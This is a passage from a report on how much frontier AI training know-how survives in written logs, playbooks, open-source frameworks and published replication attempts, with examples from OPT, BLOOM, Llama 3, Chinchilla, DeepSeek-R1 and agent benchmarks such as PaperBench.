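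These accounts depend on memory as well as logs. Marin wrote the retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter model after the run and warns that it may contain minor inaccuracies. For the QK-Norm episode, the informal notes give a recovery time of 6.5 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. A rebuilding team could work with either number, but the difference shows why it helps to record things before the outcome is known. In 2026 Marin published its prediction of the final loss, 2.252, before it launched a run with a 129-billion-parameter model. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the actual loss was lower.

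### BLOOM's chronicles and Llama 3's interruptions

BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. It started the run on 11 March 2022 on 416 A100 chips of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and expected to finish in three to four months (BigScience, 2022). A group so large needed written records, so BigScience kept detailed chronicles of its main training runs, copied raw logs to a public site every hour, and collected the most important findings in a separate file of lessons.

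Some of these lessons are rules that a reader can apply to other models. One concerns the spread of the parameters' random starting values, which BigScience set to

σ = √(2 / (5h)),

where h is the width of the model's layers. BigScience took the rule from an earlier paper and found that it made a huge difference to stability. For a trial model with a width of 11,600, the rule gives 0.0059. OPT had a width of 12,288, for which the rule gives 0.0057, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.006, which they took from Nvidia's public code. A formula that includes the width is more useful to someone building a different model than the bare number 0.006. It isn't the only one that works, however. The developers of a 530-billion-parameter model used a spread about 9 percent smaller than the rule gives.

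The chronicles also record remedies that usually failed. When BigScience changed the random seed after the error jumped, the problem tended to reappear somewhere else.

Meta published much less about the day-to-day decisions behind Llama 3, but its paper includes a table of interruptions on a far larger cluster. *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures* reports that Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned, during 54 days of training the 405-billion-parameter version on 16,384 H100 chips. More than 90 percent of the time still went to useful training. A slide presentation on large training runs, sam.onl (2026), lists these figures alongside OPT's and adds that software handled 99 percent of the recoveries.

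Hardware faults caused roughly 105 restarts in two months of OPT's training, or one for every 570 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip running for one day). Llama 3 had one unplanned interruption for every 2,100 chip-days. The counts may not cover exactly the same kinds of event, but Llama 3's rate was clearly lower, and its larger cluster also needed far less manual work per failure. This suggests that the know-how for handling hardware faults had moved from people into software in less than three years.

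Other open projects preserve raw material for later study. LLM360, a fully open effort like Olmo, published copies of its 65-billion-parameter K2 model from around two jumps in the error, so that other researchers can examine the model as the fault happens. Some records are more fragile. Hall's *Olmo 7B Replication* describes in a few sentences how Marin set up its attempt to retrace an Olmo run, but gives the result only in an interactive chart on a company's website. If the site closes, a saved copy of the text will not include the result.

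### From experience to instructions

Logs are tiring to read, and the useful entry may be many pages in. Playbooks organize the same experience by task. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* was an early attempt to share what it called the "hidden knowledge" of large training runs. The company, which hosts open models, published two much longer guides in 2025.

The *Ultra-Scale Playbook* compares ways of dividing training among chips, using more than 4,000 experiments on up to 512 chips. It explains how each method affects memory, communication and idle time, so a reader with different chips can repeat the reasoning with new numbers. That is difficult to do from DeepSeek's description of its own finished layout.

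The *Smol Training Playbook* documents the development of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from the decision to train it through post-training. After about 1 trillion tokens, the engineers noticed that it was doing worse than their previous, smaller model at the same stage. They trained small models with and without splitting each layer across several chips, and only the split version showed the fault. The software had given every chip the same random seed, so different parts of a layer started with related values. The engineers fixed the bug and restarted training. Without records of an earlier, healthy run, they might have finished training without noticing the problem.

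Some advice recurs in guides from different teams. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) tells its users to convert the text to tokens once, fix the mixture, and make sure every restart reads the same data. It warns that the file system will slow them down more than the conversion. *From Detection to Recovery*, a report on a run with 504 chips, describes a storage bottleneck that appeared at about 60 machines after tests on two to four machines had missed it. Five organisations had to combine their measurements to find the cause. They also compared 751 measurements with ten chip failures and found that no single measurement reliably gave warning of a failure.

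Much of the useful advice is mundane. Imbue, an AI company, set up a separate network for managing its cluster. Otherwise, staff would have had to configure hundreds of machines by hand with a USB drive, a keyboard and a monitor.

Training teams do adopt written advice. Marin's *ZLoss vs Not* cites papers on Google's PaLM model and on Olmo for a stabilising technique that adds α(log Z)² to the error, where Z grows with the model's raw scores for possible next tokens and α is a small constant. When problems appeared in the last layer of a later model, the team fixed them with this technique, as *Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill* records. The error had risen only long after the gradient in that layer exploded, so the written record kept the engineers from searching the wrong part of the run.

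### How far the lessons reach

The most detailed public logs describe runs well below the frontier. The compute estimates below assume six operations per active parameter per token. Closed developers rarely publish their own compute figures, so a conservative point of comparison is the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Run | Chips | Approximate operations | Shortfall from 10²⁶ | Public record |
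|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 3 × 10²³ | 300 times | Daily logbook |
| Marin 32B | About 1,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 80 times | Logs, notes and retrospective |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 times | Table of interruptions, but no logbook |

Llama 3 comes fairly close to the legal threshold, but its public record is the least detailed of the three. Compute has not risen steadily across recent runs with open logs. Marin's 129-billion-parameter run of 2026 used about 10²³ operations, fewer than OPT.

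The gap in chips is even wider. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, like those now planned, could run about 700,000 chips of the kind Meta used for Llama 3, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, a training run using all of them would have a chip failure or other unplanned interruption about every four minutes, compared with every three hours for Meta.

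Saving the model at intervals is one procedure whose logic carries over. A standard approximation for the best interval is

τ = √(2δM),

where δ is the time needed to save a copy and M is the average time between failures. If saving takes one minute, a cluster like Meta's should save about every 19 minutes, and it would lose around 10 percent of its time to saving and repeated work. With a failure every four minutes, the same calculation gives a loss of about two-thirds, and the approximation itself becomes unreliable. The engineers would have to save copies much faster or let the healthy machines carry on without the failed one. They could work this out from the formula, but not by copying Meta's schedule.

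Tests based on comparison should carry over best. Engineers can compare training error with error on held-out text at any scale, and they can run a small model with and without a suspect piece of software. Checks for leaked test data, poor shuffling and slow storage also don't depend on a particular chip, and neither does keeping spare machines ready, as the OPT team did.

Exact settings become outdated much faster. OPT's engineers found that the best settings differed between the A100 and its predecessor, the V100, according to Teague. Much of their trouble with the scale factor came from their 16-bit format. Developers now generally use bfloat16, which can represent a much wider range of numbers and normally doesn't need a scale factor. Most newer runs therefore have no equivalent of the scale factor, the logbook's most useful warning sign.

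New hardware doesn't always make experience obsolete. The Marin team switched to an older generation of Google's chips partway through its 32-billion-parameter run, and Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that this took only a slight change to how the software managed memory. But the team stayed with one manufacturer and one well-maintained set of software tools. OPT's logbook entries, by contrast, refer to metaseq, training code that Meta no longer maintains.

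The logs are also less useful for newer methods. OPT, BLOOM, Marin 32B and Llama 3 405B all use every parameter for every token, so their records can't show how a router fails in a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek's. They mostly cover initial training, too. When Marin published its retrospective, it had not yet produced a version of the 32-billion-parameter model with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The *Smol Training Playbook* does cover post-training, but for a model with 3 billion parameters. The 2037 team would have no public logbook for long reinforcement learning runs on the largest models.

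## Open training software and how it stops working

Advice in a logbook helps only engineers who read and believe it. Developers can also build the advice into software, as they did with recovery from hardware faults between OPT and Llama 3. The 2037 team could then use some of its predecessors' know-how without fully understanding it, if the archived code still runs and gives the right answers.

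### How a framework splits a model

A distributed training framework first has to solve a memory problem. With 32-bit numbers and the common optimizer Adam, training takes 16 bytes per parameter: 4 for the parameter, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the optimizer's running averages. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) puts the total for a model with 1 billion parameters at 16 GB. At that rate, Llama 3's 405 billion parameters need about 6,500 GB, which would fill 81 chips with 80 GB of memory each, before counting any intermediate results.

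The simplest way to use several chips is data parallelism. Every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch, and the chips average their gradients after each step so that the copies stay identical. This speeds up training but wastes memory on duplicates. Sharding removes the duplicates by giving each chip only a fraction of the optimizer's records and, if necessary, of the gradients and parameters too. On eight chips, sharding only the optimizer's records cuts the 16 GB to 9 GB per chip, and sharding everything cuts it to 2 GB, but the chips must send one another more data at every step.

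Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a layer across chips. Suppose one output of a layer is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. One chip computes 1 × 3 = 3, another computes 2 × 4 = 8, and they add their results over the network. If a bug makes the program skip the addition, one chip continues with 3 and the other with 8, and the program doesn't crash.

Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers, and the groups pass results along like an assembly line. The later groups have nothing to do until the first results reach them. If the software cuts each batch into m pieces and sends them through p equally fast groups, the chips are idle for a fraction

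(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

of the time. With four groups, that is 27 percent for eight pieces and 9 percent for 32.

Mixture-of-experts models also allow expert parallelism, in which each chip holds some of the experts and each token is sent over the network to the chips that hold the experts selected for it.

Large runs combine these methods. In *TorchTitan*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) briefly trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on 512 chips, using 8-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline groups and 4-way sharding (8 × 16 × 4 = 512). Each chip held about 0.8 billion parameters, which take 12.7 GB by the 16-byte rule. Measured memory use was around 80 GB because the chips also held intermediate results and other working data. Changing only the order in which pieces moved through the pipeline made training 30 percent faster.

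The framework also saves checkpoints. To resume training properly, the software needs the parameters, the optimizer state, the position in the learning rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the place in the data. Foreman reports a 232 GB checkpoint for a 20-billion-parameter model. Saving it held up training for 23.6 seconds, or 5.4 seconds when the software wrote most of it in the background. A careless implementation of background saving could crash the whole job, because the saved data competed with the training messages for the same network.

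### What the code stores and what it leaves to the user

Four public frameworks contain much of this know-how. Nvidia's Megatron-LM is best known for tensor parallelism, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed for sharding. Meta's TorchTitan combines both with pipeline parallelism and runs on PyTorch, the most widely used library for building and training neural networks. Google's MaxText uses JAX, an alternative to PyTorch, and relies on a compiler for much of the work of splitting training across chips.

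Users of these frameworks don't have to work out the order in which thousands of chips must exchange messages, or write code to load a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of chips. TorchTitan can do this loading because its checkpoints record where each piece of each parameter belongs. When a job stalls, a tool called Flight Recorder helps users find the chip that failed to join an exchange.

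But users still have to choose the split. Liang and colleagues advise starting with sharding, which is often enough for up to 512 chips. They would usually keep tensor parallelism within one machine, which limits it to eight chips, and add a pipeline above about 4,000 chips. This advice is useful, but their experiments stopped at 512 chips, so a team with 20,000 would have to test the advice for larger runs itself.

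Frameworks also leave the training settings to the user. Argonne National Laboratory trained a 2-billion-parameter model to completion with code based on TorchTitan. When its engineers tried an 80-billion-parameter model, three optimizers failed within the first 14 steps, with no prior warning from the software. Foreman blames the 16-bit number format at the larger model's width and recommends raising the learning rate more slowly at the start.

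A team has to prepare its cluster before it can start a framework. Imbue had to set up the individual machines in its cluster of 4,088 H100 chips, connect the high-speed network and check that every machine was healthy.

### The layers underneath

A framework depends on layers of other software, and a change in any of them can break code that nobody has edited. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) traced 88 training errors that had produced no error message. The errors came from every level, with users' own code and frameworks causing 32 percent each, mathematical operations and hardware 12 percent each, and compilers 8 percent. The researchers picked well-documented cases with known causes, so these shares may not match how often each layer fails.

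Training frameworks depend on Python packages, and if the installation file doesn't fix their exact versions, a new installation gets whatever is current. Many frameworks also use Nvidia's Transformer Engine, a package of fast routines for language models. According to Ecosyste.ms' *NVIDIA/TransformerEngine issues and pull requests*, one user found that Transformer Engine's development version no longer compiled with the development version of another Nvidia component.

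The next layer is PyTorch or JAX. NVIDIA's *Release Notes Release 1.2.1* for Transformer Engine warn that recent versions of PyTorch could make Transformer Engine compute some statistics incorrectly when training with 8-bit numbers. Upgrading PyTorch, a lower layer, could therefore change the results without stopping the program.

Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026) found in *Production Pre-Training at Scale* that the communication library for Intel's chips, which carries messages between them, silently ignored a time limit in their training code. A stalled job therefore kept occupying the machine until its reserved time ran out.

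PyTorch's compiler turns a model's operations into fast instructions for the chip. Jiang and colleagues describe a bug that could make the compiler reuse old instructions when it should have produced new ones, so that training continued without changing the model's parameters.

Drivers and firmware control the chips and network cards directly. A new chip usually needs a new driver and newer versions of the libraries above it, so replacing the hardware can force changes as far up as the framework. The new chip may also have a different amount of memory or lack a number format that the old code uses. DeepSeek's communication code, for instance, is suited only to chips and networks similar to those it was written for.

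### Code that fails, slows down or goes wrong

Build failures are the easiest to deal with. The computer prints an error, an engineer fixes it, and the next attempt shows whether the fix worked. This can take weeks if each repair exposes another fault, but the team knows the code is still broken.

Code that runs slowly can be almost as harmful to a team with a deadline. In a 128-chip test by Liang and colleagues, a compiler and 8-bit arithmetic raised the speed from 5,645 to 9,319 tokens per second per chip. If a rebuilding team lost both, a run that should take three months would take almost five. The program would still produce a correct model, and engineers who had never seen it run at full speed might not notice anything wrong.

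Python can delay the start of a large job. When a Python program starts, it reads thousands of small files, which takes seconds on a laptop. When 50,000 copies start together on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, they overload the shared file system. Foreman's solution copies the files to a few machines, which copy them to others, and so on. This got the whole supercomputer ready in under 13 minutes, whereas ordinary copying took one to two hours on more than 256 machines.

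The most dangerous code runs at full speed but trains a worse model. One example is an error in gradient accumulation that became widely known in 2024. Gradient accumulation lets a chip with little memory simulate a large batch by processing several small batches in turn and adding up their gradients before changing the parameters. Four batches of eight texts should therefore have the same effect as one batch of 32.

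If small batch i contains mᵢ tokens with a total prediction error of Lᵢ, the correct average over G batches is

(L₁ + … + L_G) / (m₁ + … + m_G).

Many programs instead averaged each batch separately and then averaged the results:

(1/G) × (L₁/m₁ + … + L_G/m_G).

Suppose one batch has 10 tokens with a total error of 30, and another has 90 tokens with a total error of 90. The correct average is 120/100 = 1.2, but the second formula gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2. Each token in the short batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one, so the model learns too much from short texts.

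In *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), Daniel and Michael, who develop the training library Unsloth, credit a user named Zhaofeng with noticing the problem in 2021. Many people attributed it to harmless rounding. After another user rediscovered it in October 2024, Daniel and Michael removed the division by the number of tokens. The mismatched error curves then lined up, which showed that the division was at fault. Hugging Face announced a corrected version of its own software within a day (*Fixing Gradient Accumulation*, 2024). The error had lasted about three years, although fixing it took only a few lines of code.

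*PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducibility* (muellerzr, 2024) reports that most training frameworks had the problem. The damage is harder to estimate. The two formulas agree when all batches have the same number of tokens, and developers usually cut the text for initial training into equal pieces, so post-training on texts of varying length probably suffered more. Daniel and Michael showed that the error changed a model's parameters several times as much as rounding did, but they didn't measure whether the finished model was less capable.

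Similar errors have occurred since. When Hugging Face released version 4.57 of its Transformers library, Unsloth scaled the loss twice for some models until mmathew23 submitted a correction. A 2026 change to DeepSpeed, *Fix shared loss gradient accumulation*, corrects a case in which the software scaled only part of the gradient.

Splitting a model across chips makes such errors harder to notice. During BLOOM's training, a DeepSpeed bug limited the size of certain gradients on the first chip of a group but not on the others. The affected layers were so small that every chip kept its own copy, and the copies slowly drifted apart. Jiang and colleagues report that the prediction error looked normal and that BLOOM's developers noticed the drift only after 10 days, while investigating something else. They needed 9 more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues recreated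 the bug in a small model, merging the copies after 4,000 steps raised the error on test text by 4.7 percent.

### How much old code still runs

Nobody has measured how quickly frontier training code stops working, but researchers have re-run ordinary scientific code on a large scale. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2023) covers notebooks, which are documents that combine code, explanations and results. The researchers downloaded 27,271 notebooks found through the biomedical literature and tried to run the 15,817 that were written in Python and came with a standard list of required packages.

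| Stage reached | Notebooks | Share of those tried |
|---|---|---|
| Tried | 15,817 | 100% |
| All listed packages installed | 10,388 | 66% |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 | 8% |
| Gave the original results | 879 | 6% |

Twenty-seven percent of the notebooks that ran to the end gave different results from the published ones. Some of these differences may come from deliberate randomness, but a reader who checked only that the code ran would have missed all of them.

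These numbers don't give a rate of decay, because many notebooks were incomplete from the start. Their authors had left out packages or data, or had used file paths that existed only on their own computers. An earlier study of 1.4 million notebooks found that 4 percent gave the same results when rerun. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that, in a follow-up, the researchers raised the success rate from 4.9 to 15 percent by running the blocks of code in different orders. So in many cases the code was fine but the notebook didn't record the order in which its author had run it.

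Training frameworks have professional maintainers and automatic tests, so they should fare better than a lone scientist's notebook, but they also depend much more closely on particular chips. Argonne's replacement of its old framework is a better comparison. The laboratory had chosen that framework, a version of Megatron-DeepSpeed, because no other could train at scale on Intel's chips. Nobody was actively maintaining it, and by early 2026 keeping it working took more effort than moving to TorchTitan.

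The first attempt went wrong, but the prediction error showed no sign of it. The new code stored the parameters in a 16-bit format, in which the gap between 1.0 and the next number up is about 0.0078. The parameters of some layers started at exactly 1.0, and each training step should have changed them by about 0.000016, but the computer rounded every change away. Those layers had learned nothing by step 17,400. The engineers became suspicious because the model's score on a science test stayed close to the score expected from guessing.

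With 32-bit storage, the new code worked. After the same number of training tokens, its prediction error was within about 0.02 of the old code's, no more than the normal variation between runs. Foreman and colleagues showed that a team can move a large training project to a new framework without losing quality. But they knew the project well and could compare the new code's results with the old code's on the same machine. To check a port of metaseq, the OPT code that Meta no longer maintains, the 2037 team would need either a machine that still ran the original or precise records of what the original computed.

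### Two kinds of pause

The danger to code depends on what happens to chips and software during the pause. Suppose a government stores the 20,000 chips in 2027 together with their drivers, libraries and frameworks. The code should still run in 2037, since it would use the same chips and software, but the hardware will have aged. If 5 percent of the chips failed permanently each year, about 12,000 would be left, and the factories might no longer make spare parts. The software would also keep its undiscovered bugs. For example, a copy stored in September 2024 would still have the gradient accumulation error that was corrected in October.

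If chips and libraries keep changing and people may still train small models, PyTorch and JAX would probably stay in good condition because many people would use them every day. But nobody would be running a pipeline across thousands of chips, so its faults would go unreported, and maintainers might delete the code as useless. Frequent updates could also introduce errors. Foreman's team merged updates to TorchTitan 46 times in seven weeks. That pace would mean about 3,400 merges in ten years, and if each had a one in a thousand chance of introducing a silent error, the chance of at least one would be 97 percent. Developers would find some of these errors, and the pace would probably fall during a pause, but somebody would still have to test the parts that nobody was using.

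Much of this testing can be done on small machines. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found three new silent bugs in Megatron-LM and Transformer Engine using a single machine with eight chips. This worked because faults in the logic of tensor or pipeline parallelism also occur when a tiny model runs on a few chips. If a pause allowed such runs, the untested parts would mainly be those that depend on size, such as network congestion and recovery from constant hardware failures.

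### Keeping the code usable

Containers are the usual remedy for missing or incompatible packages. A container is a file that holds a program and its libraries, so the program doesn't depend on what the user has installed. Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, built containers automatically for 443 old notebooks. This solved 66.7 percent of the earlier package problems, but 53.7 percent of the notebooks still reproduced little of their original output, and some that had worked before now failed. A developer who saved a container before the pause would do better than researchers who had to guess its contents years later. The container would still rely on the driver and chip of the machine that runs it, so it protects only the layers above them.

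Source archives such as Software Heritage guard against deletion by collecting public code along with its history of changes. The history is also valuable because developers often explain a change when they make it. The DeepSpeed correction, for example, comes with a short account of the fault and its cause. But the source code won't run without a working compiler and driver, and chip makers don't publish all of theirs.

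Even a small amount of stored hardware can help. Sixty-four old chips could not train a frontier model, but they could run the original software on a small example to produce correct answers for checking a new version. A system this small would avoid many of the problems of preserving an entire data centre, and a few spare machines could keep it running for a long time.

Periodic tests would use those answers. After every update, Argonne's engineers train for 50 steps with fixed data and fixed random seeds, and accept the update only if the prediction error, gradient size and peak memory exactly match the old values. The test once caught an update that made the software report a first-step prediction error of 1.07 instead of about 12.8. The update did not affect training itself, but every later reading would also have been wrong.

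Exact matching doesn't work between different makes of chip, because they round numbers differently. Foreman and colleagues list a test that works across manufacturers as an unsolved problem. TTrace partly solves it. It runs a trusted single-chip version twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input, to estimate how large rounding differences should be. It then compares the version under test with the trusted one. In two examples, bugs produced differences about 100 times as large as rounding did. TTrace found one of them in 54 seconds, while the usual method of watching the error curve took 6 hours and 40 minutes. Its main limitation is that the trusted version has to fit on a single chip.

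Another approach is to check rules that should always hold, such as every copy of a layer staying the same. TrainCheck, which Jiang and colleagues built after studying the 88 errors, learns such rules from training programs that work correctly. It detected 18 of 20 real errors within one training step. An archive could include these rules with the code, and they would be easier to carry over to new software than a list of exact correct numbers.

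With all of these methods, somebody has to fix the faults that the tests find. Companies and universities that train small models would maintain the features they use, but a pause agreement might have to include funding for work on the rest. AI coding agents could do much of the repair work, especially when code won't build, because the error messages show whether they are making progress. Silent errors are harder for them. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), which uses language models to search for such errors, notes that comparing results from two kinds of processor reveals numerical differences but not other kinds of wrong behaviour. An agent without reliable reference answers could therefore port a framework, see an error curve that looks healthy and stop too early, just as Argonne's engineers were misled for thousands of steps.

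The timing of the repairs also affects the written floor. If agents keep the code working during the pause, the repaired code joins the surviving records and raises the floor. If the archive contains only broken code and the 2037 team uses an agent to fix it, the team may get just as far, but it will need an AI model that the pause agreement may not have let it keep.

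## Attempts to rebuild AI results from published descriptions

Frontier developers keep most of their training code private, so for many methods the 2037 team would have a description but no code to run. Several groups have tried to rebuild published AI results from descriptions alone. Their attempts are the most direct tests so far of how much know-how survives in writing.

### GPT-3

When OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, it kept the model's parameters and training code private. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, examines how GPT-3 and eight similar models were developed. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months, but it wasn't trying to copy GPT-3. Meta was, and it released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier found only one other group that had explicitly set out to copy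 GPT-3, the research collective EleutherAI, which got as far as a 20-billion-parameter model that performed significantly worse.

Most of the 23 months passed before Meta's engineers began, so the delay is a poor measure of how hard the work was. They had their chips for only three months. OpenAI's paper gave them the architecture and the main settings, and they could use training frameworks that Nvidia and Microsoft had published. Meta's chips were also up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computation for GPT-3, including trials, and that Meta spent about $6 million on OPT. The GPT-3 estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three. OpenAI's core team had 25 people and Meta's had 11.

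On 14 tests for which both models had scores, OPT's accuracy was about 2 percent lower on average, which just met the study's standard for a successful copy. Others later argued that OPT was clearly the weaker model overall, and Cottier has since written that he probably wouldn't class it as a success if he were starting again. Nobody has established why the models performed differently. The training text is a plausible cause, because OpenAI never released its own.

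Cottier attributes the slow spread of such models mainly to the cost of chips, and secondarily to a shortage of people with the right experience. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles, because data was comparatively cheap and most of the ideas were public. The published record for a 2020 model therefore seems to have been fairly complete, at least for readers who already had the right experience.

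The study also includes a rough model of how computing power can make up for a lack of skill. With about $2 million for computation, a group copying GPT-3 in 2022 would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have tolerated more failures and slower code, and four people with a combined two years of full-time experience with models of at least a billion parameters would have been enough. The numbers are partly guesswork, but they suggest that a fivefold larger budget can replace a great deal of expertise.

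### The Chinchilla analysis

A group that copied GPT-3 a little later could have used about a third of the computation by following a DeepMind paper published in March 2022. DeepMind had trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. It concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, so it trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on about 20 tokens per parameter.

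DeepMind reached this conclusion by three methods. The third fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat this fit at the research institute Epoch AI. DeepMind had not published its data, so they recovered the results of about 240 training runs from a chart. The chart was a vector image, which stores the position and colour of every point, and the colours stood for prediction errors. This gave them each error to within about 0.01.

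"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" reports scaling-law constants that do not match DeepMind's. DeepMind's published fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted its other two methods and the way it had trained Chinchilla. The fit's margin of error was also implausibly narrow. DeepMind would have needed around 600,000 training runs to justify it, and it probably had fewer than 500.

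Besiroglu and colleagues eventually found two causes. The first was that DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper's text. With 100 billion training tokens, this rounding makes the term B/D^β about 13 percent too large. The more precise value survived only in comments in the paper's source file, which do not appear in the PDF. The second cause was that the fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, so it stopped before finding the best constants. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this after the first version of the replication came out. With the error corrected, the third method also gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

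The 2037 team could repeat most of this investigation. It could see that the three methods disagreed and could fit the curve again from the chart, but it could not ask DeepMind what had gone wrong. It would also need the right files, because an archive of printed pages or scanned images would lose the precise exponent and the exact positions of the points.

According to the corrected formula, a team with Chinchilla's computing budget that mistakenly trained on 70 tokens per parameter would waste only about 15 percent of it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the original advice holds up well when researchers alter the analysis in various ways. But corrections have continued, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper from the same year on systematic biases in DeepMind's second method. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers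 on scaling laws, found that researchers often leave out details that others would need to repeat the work.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 included a formula, the types of reward and the scores to aim for, but not the training code or the problems used to train the model. Hugging Face soon started the Open-R1 project to recreate the missing pieces. The project could use R1 itself to generate worked solutions as training data, but this help does not count towards the written floor.

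*DAPO* (2025) gives a much clearer account of what was missing. It describes how ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong tried to repeat one of DeepSeek's side experiments. DeepSeek had applied its reinforcement learning method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and scored 47 percent on an American mathematics competition. The ByteDance group started from the same model but scored only 30 percent with a plain version of the published method, so it looked for faults and added fixes one at a time.

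| Version of the method | Score | What the addition does |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 30% | |
| Overlong filtering | 36% | Ignores answers that the length limit cut off, instead of marking them wrong |
| Clip-Higher | 38% | Lets unlikely tokens become more likely at a faster rate |
| Soft overlong punishment | 41% | Increases the penalty gradually as an answer nears the limit |
| Token-level loss | 42% | Gives every token equal weight, however long the answer |
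| Dynamic sampling | 50% | Replaces problems on which all attempts succeed or all fail |

Clip-Higher changes a single number. To keep training stable, the standard method stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times the old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 is practically unrestricted, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Unusual ideas therefore had little chance to become common, and the model's attempts at a problem became nearly identical. The group raised the upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one unchanged.

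A careful reader could have predicted the need for two of the other remedies from the published formulas, although the problems became obvious only when somebody ran them. Under DeepSeek's formula, the model learns nothing from a problem that it always solves or never solves, and as it improved, there were more and more practice problems that it always solved. The published method also used the same arithmetic as the gradient accumulation bug, so a token in a long answer counted for less. Correcting this raised the score by only one point, but it made training more stable.

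The table can't show what DeepSeek left out. The ByteDance group suspected that the R1 paper omitted critical details, and it cited seven other projects that had run into similar difficulties. But the group used its own remedies, and DeepSeek may have avoided the same problems by other means. The two groups also used different practice problems, which could explain part of the gap. The size of each step doesn't measure the value of one remedy either, because the steps might have been different if the group had added the remedies in another order.

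Still, the group beat DeepSeek's score less than two months after DeepSeek's paper came out, using half as many training steps. The description got this expert team about two-thirds of the way to that score on the first attempt, and the team worked out the rest. It did so on a model with 32 billion parameters, where a failed experiment takes far less compute than on the full R1, which has 671 billion.

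### Controlled tests with AI agents

Human replications differ in so many ways that they are hard to compare. Since 2025, researchers have run more uniform tests with AI agents, which are language models that can write and run programs over many steps. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference. The agents had to reproduce the published results by writing all the code themselves, without looking at the original code. A grading program checked their attempts against 8,316 requirements, which the researchers had written with help from the papers' authors.

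In the main experiment, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, met 21.0 percent of the requirements, weighted by importance. OpenAI's o1 model met 13.2 percent, but it reached 24.4 percent when the testers stopped it from finishing early and told it to work piece by piece. The testers also hired eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were working towards one. Three people attempted each paper, and on three of the papers the best attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours. On the same three papers, o1 scored 26.6 percent. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour and then hardly improved, while the humans started slowly and overtook it after about a day.

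The 41 percent score is an imperfect measure of how much of the necessary information the papers contained. Forty-eight hours is a short time for such work, and a longer attempt would presumably have scored higher. Even the original code would not have earned full marks, because it was often incomplete or faulty. On the other hand, everyone who took the test had more than the published text. Starace and colleagues gave each paper an addendum in which its authors clarified points they had left vague, evidently because they thought the papers alone would not make a fair test.

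A cheaper version of the test grades only the code, without running it. o1 scored 43.4 percent on this version and 24.4 percent on the full test. Writing a program that looks like the description is much easier than getting the described result, so a team working from an archive could write such a program and still not get the result.

Scores have risen since then. Wizwand's *Experiment Reproduction on PaperBench Code (dev)* lists a best score of 64.1 percent on the code-only version as of April 2026, from a Claude Sonnet model working within a system called HiRAS. A Claude Sonnet model scored 51.1 percent on the same papers within another system, PaperCoder, so the 13-point difference came from how the agent read the papers and wrote the code. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* gives 63.5 percent for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but doesn't give the test conditions.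 That score may be for the code-only version, so it doesn't prove that agents have overtaken the human experts. All these models are weaker than the best ones of autumn 2026.

Agents do far better when they have the code. In CORE-Bench, an older test, they rerun the original programs of papers whose results are known to be reproducible. *RECLAIM* (2026), which introduces a newer, similar test, reports that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench. It also finds that the most common failures become rarer as agents improve, although agents still tend to stop working too early. Other tests give agents less help. *NatureBench* (2026) lists, among others, AutoExperiment, which hides parts of a working program, and FIRE-Bench, which gives the agent only a broad question that researchers have already answered.

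### What a better description is worth

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) came close to directly measuring how much written records help in rebuilding a result. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, they kept the agents, time and chips the same and varied only the written hints.

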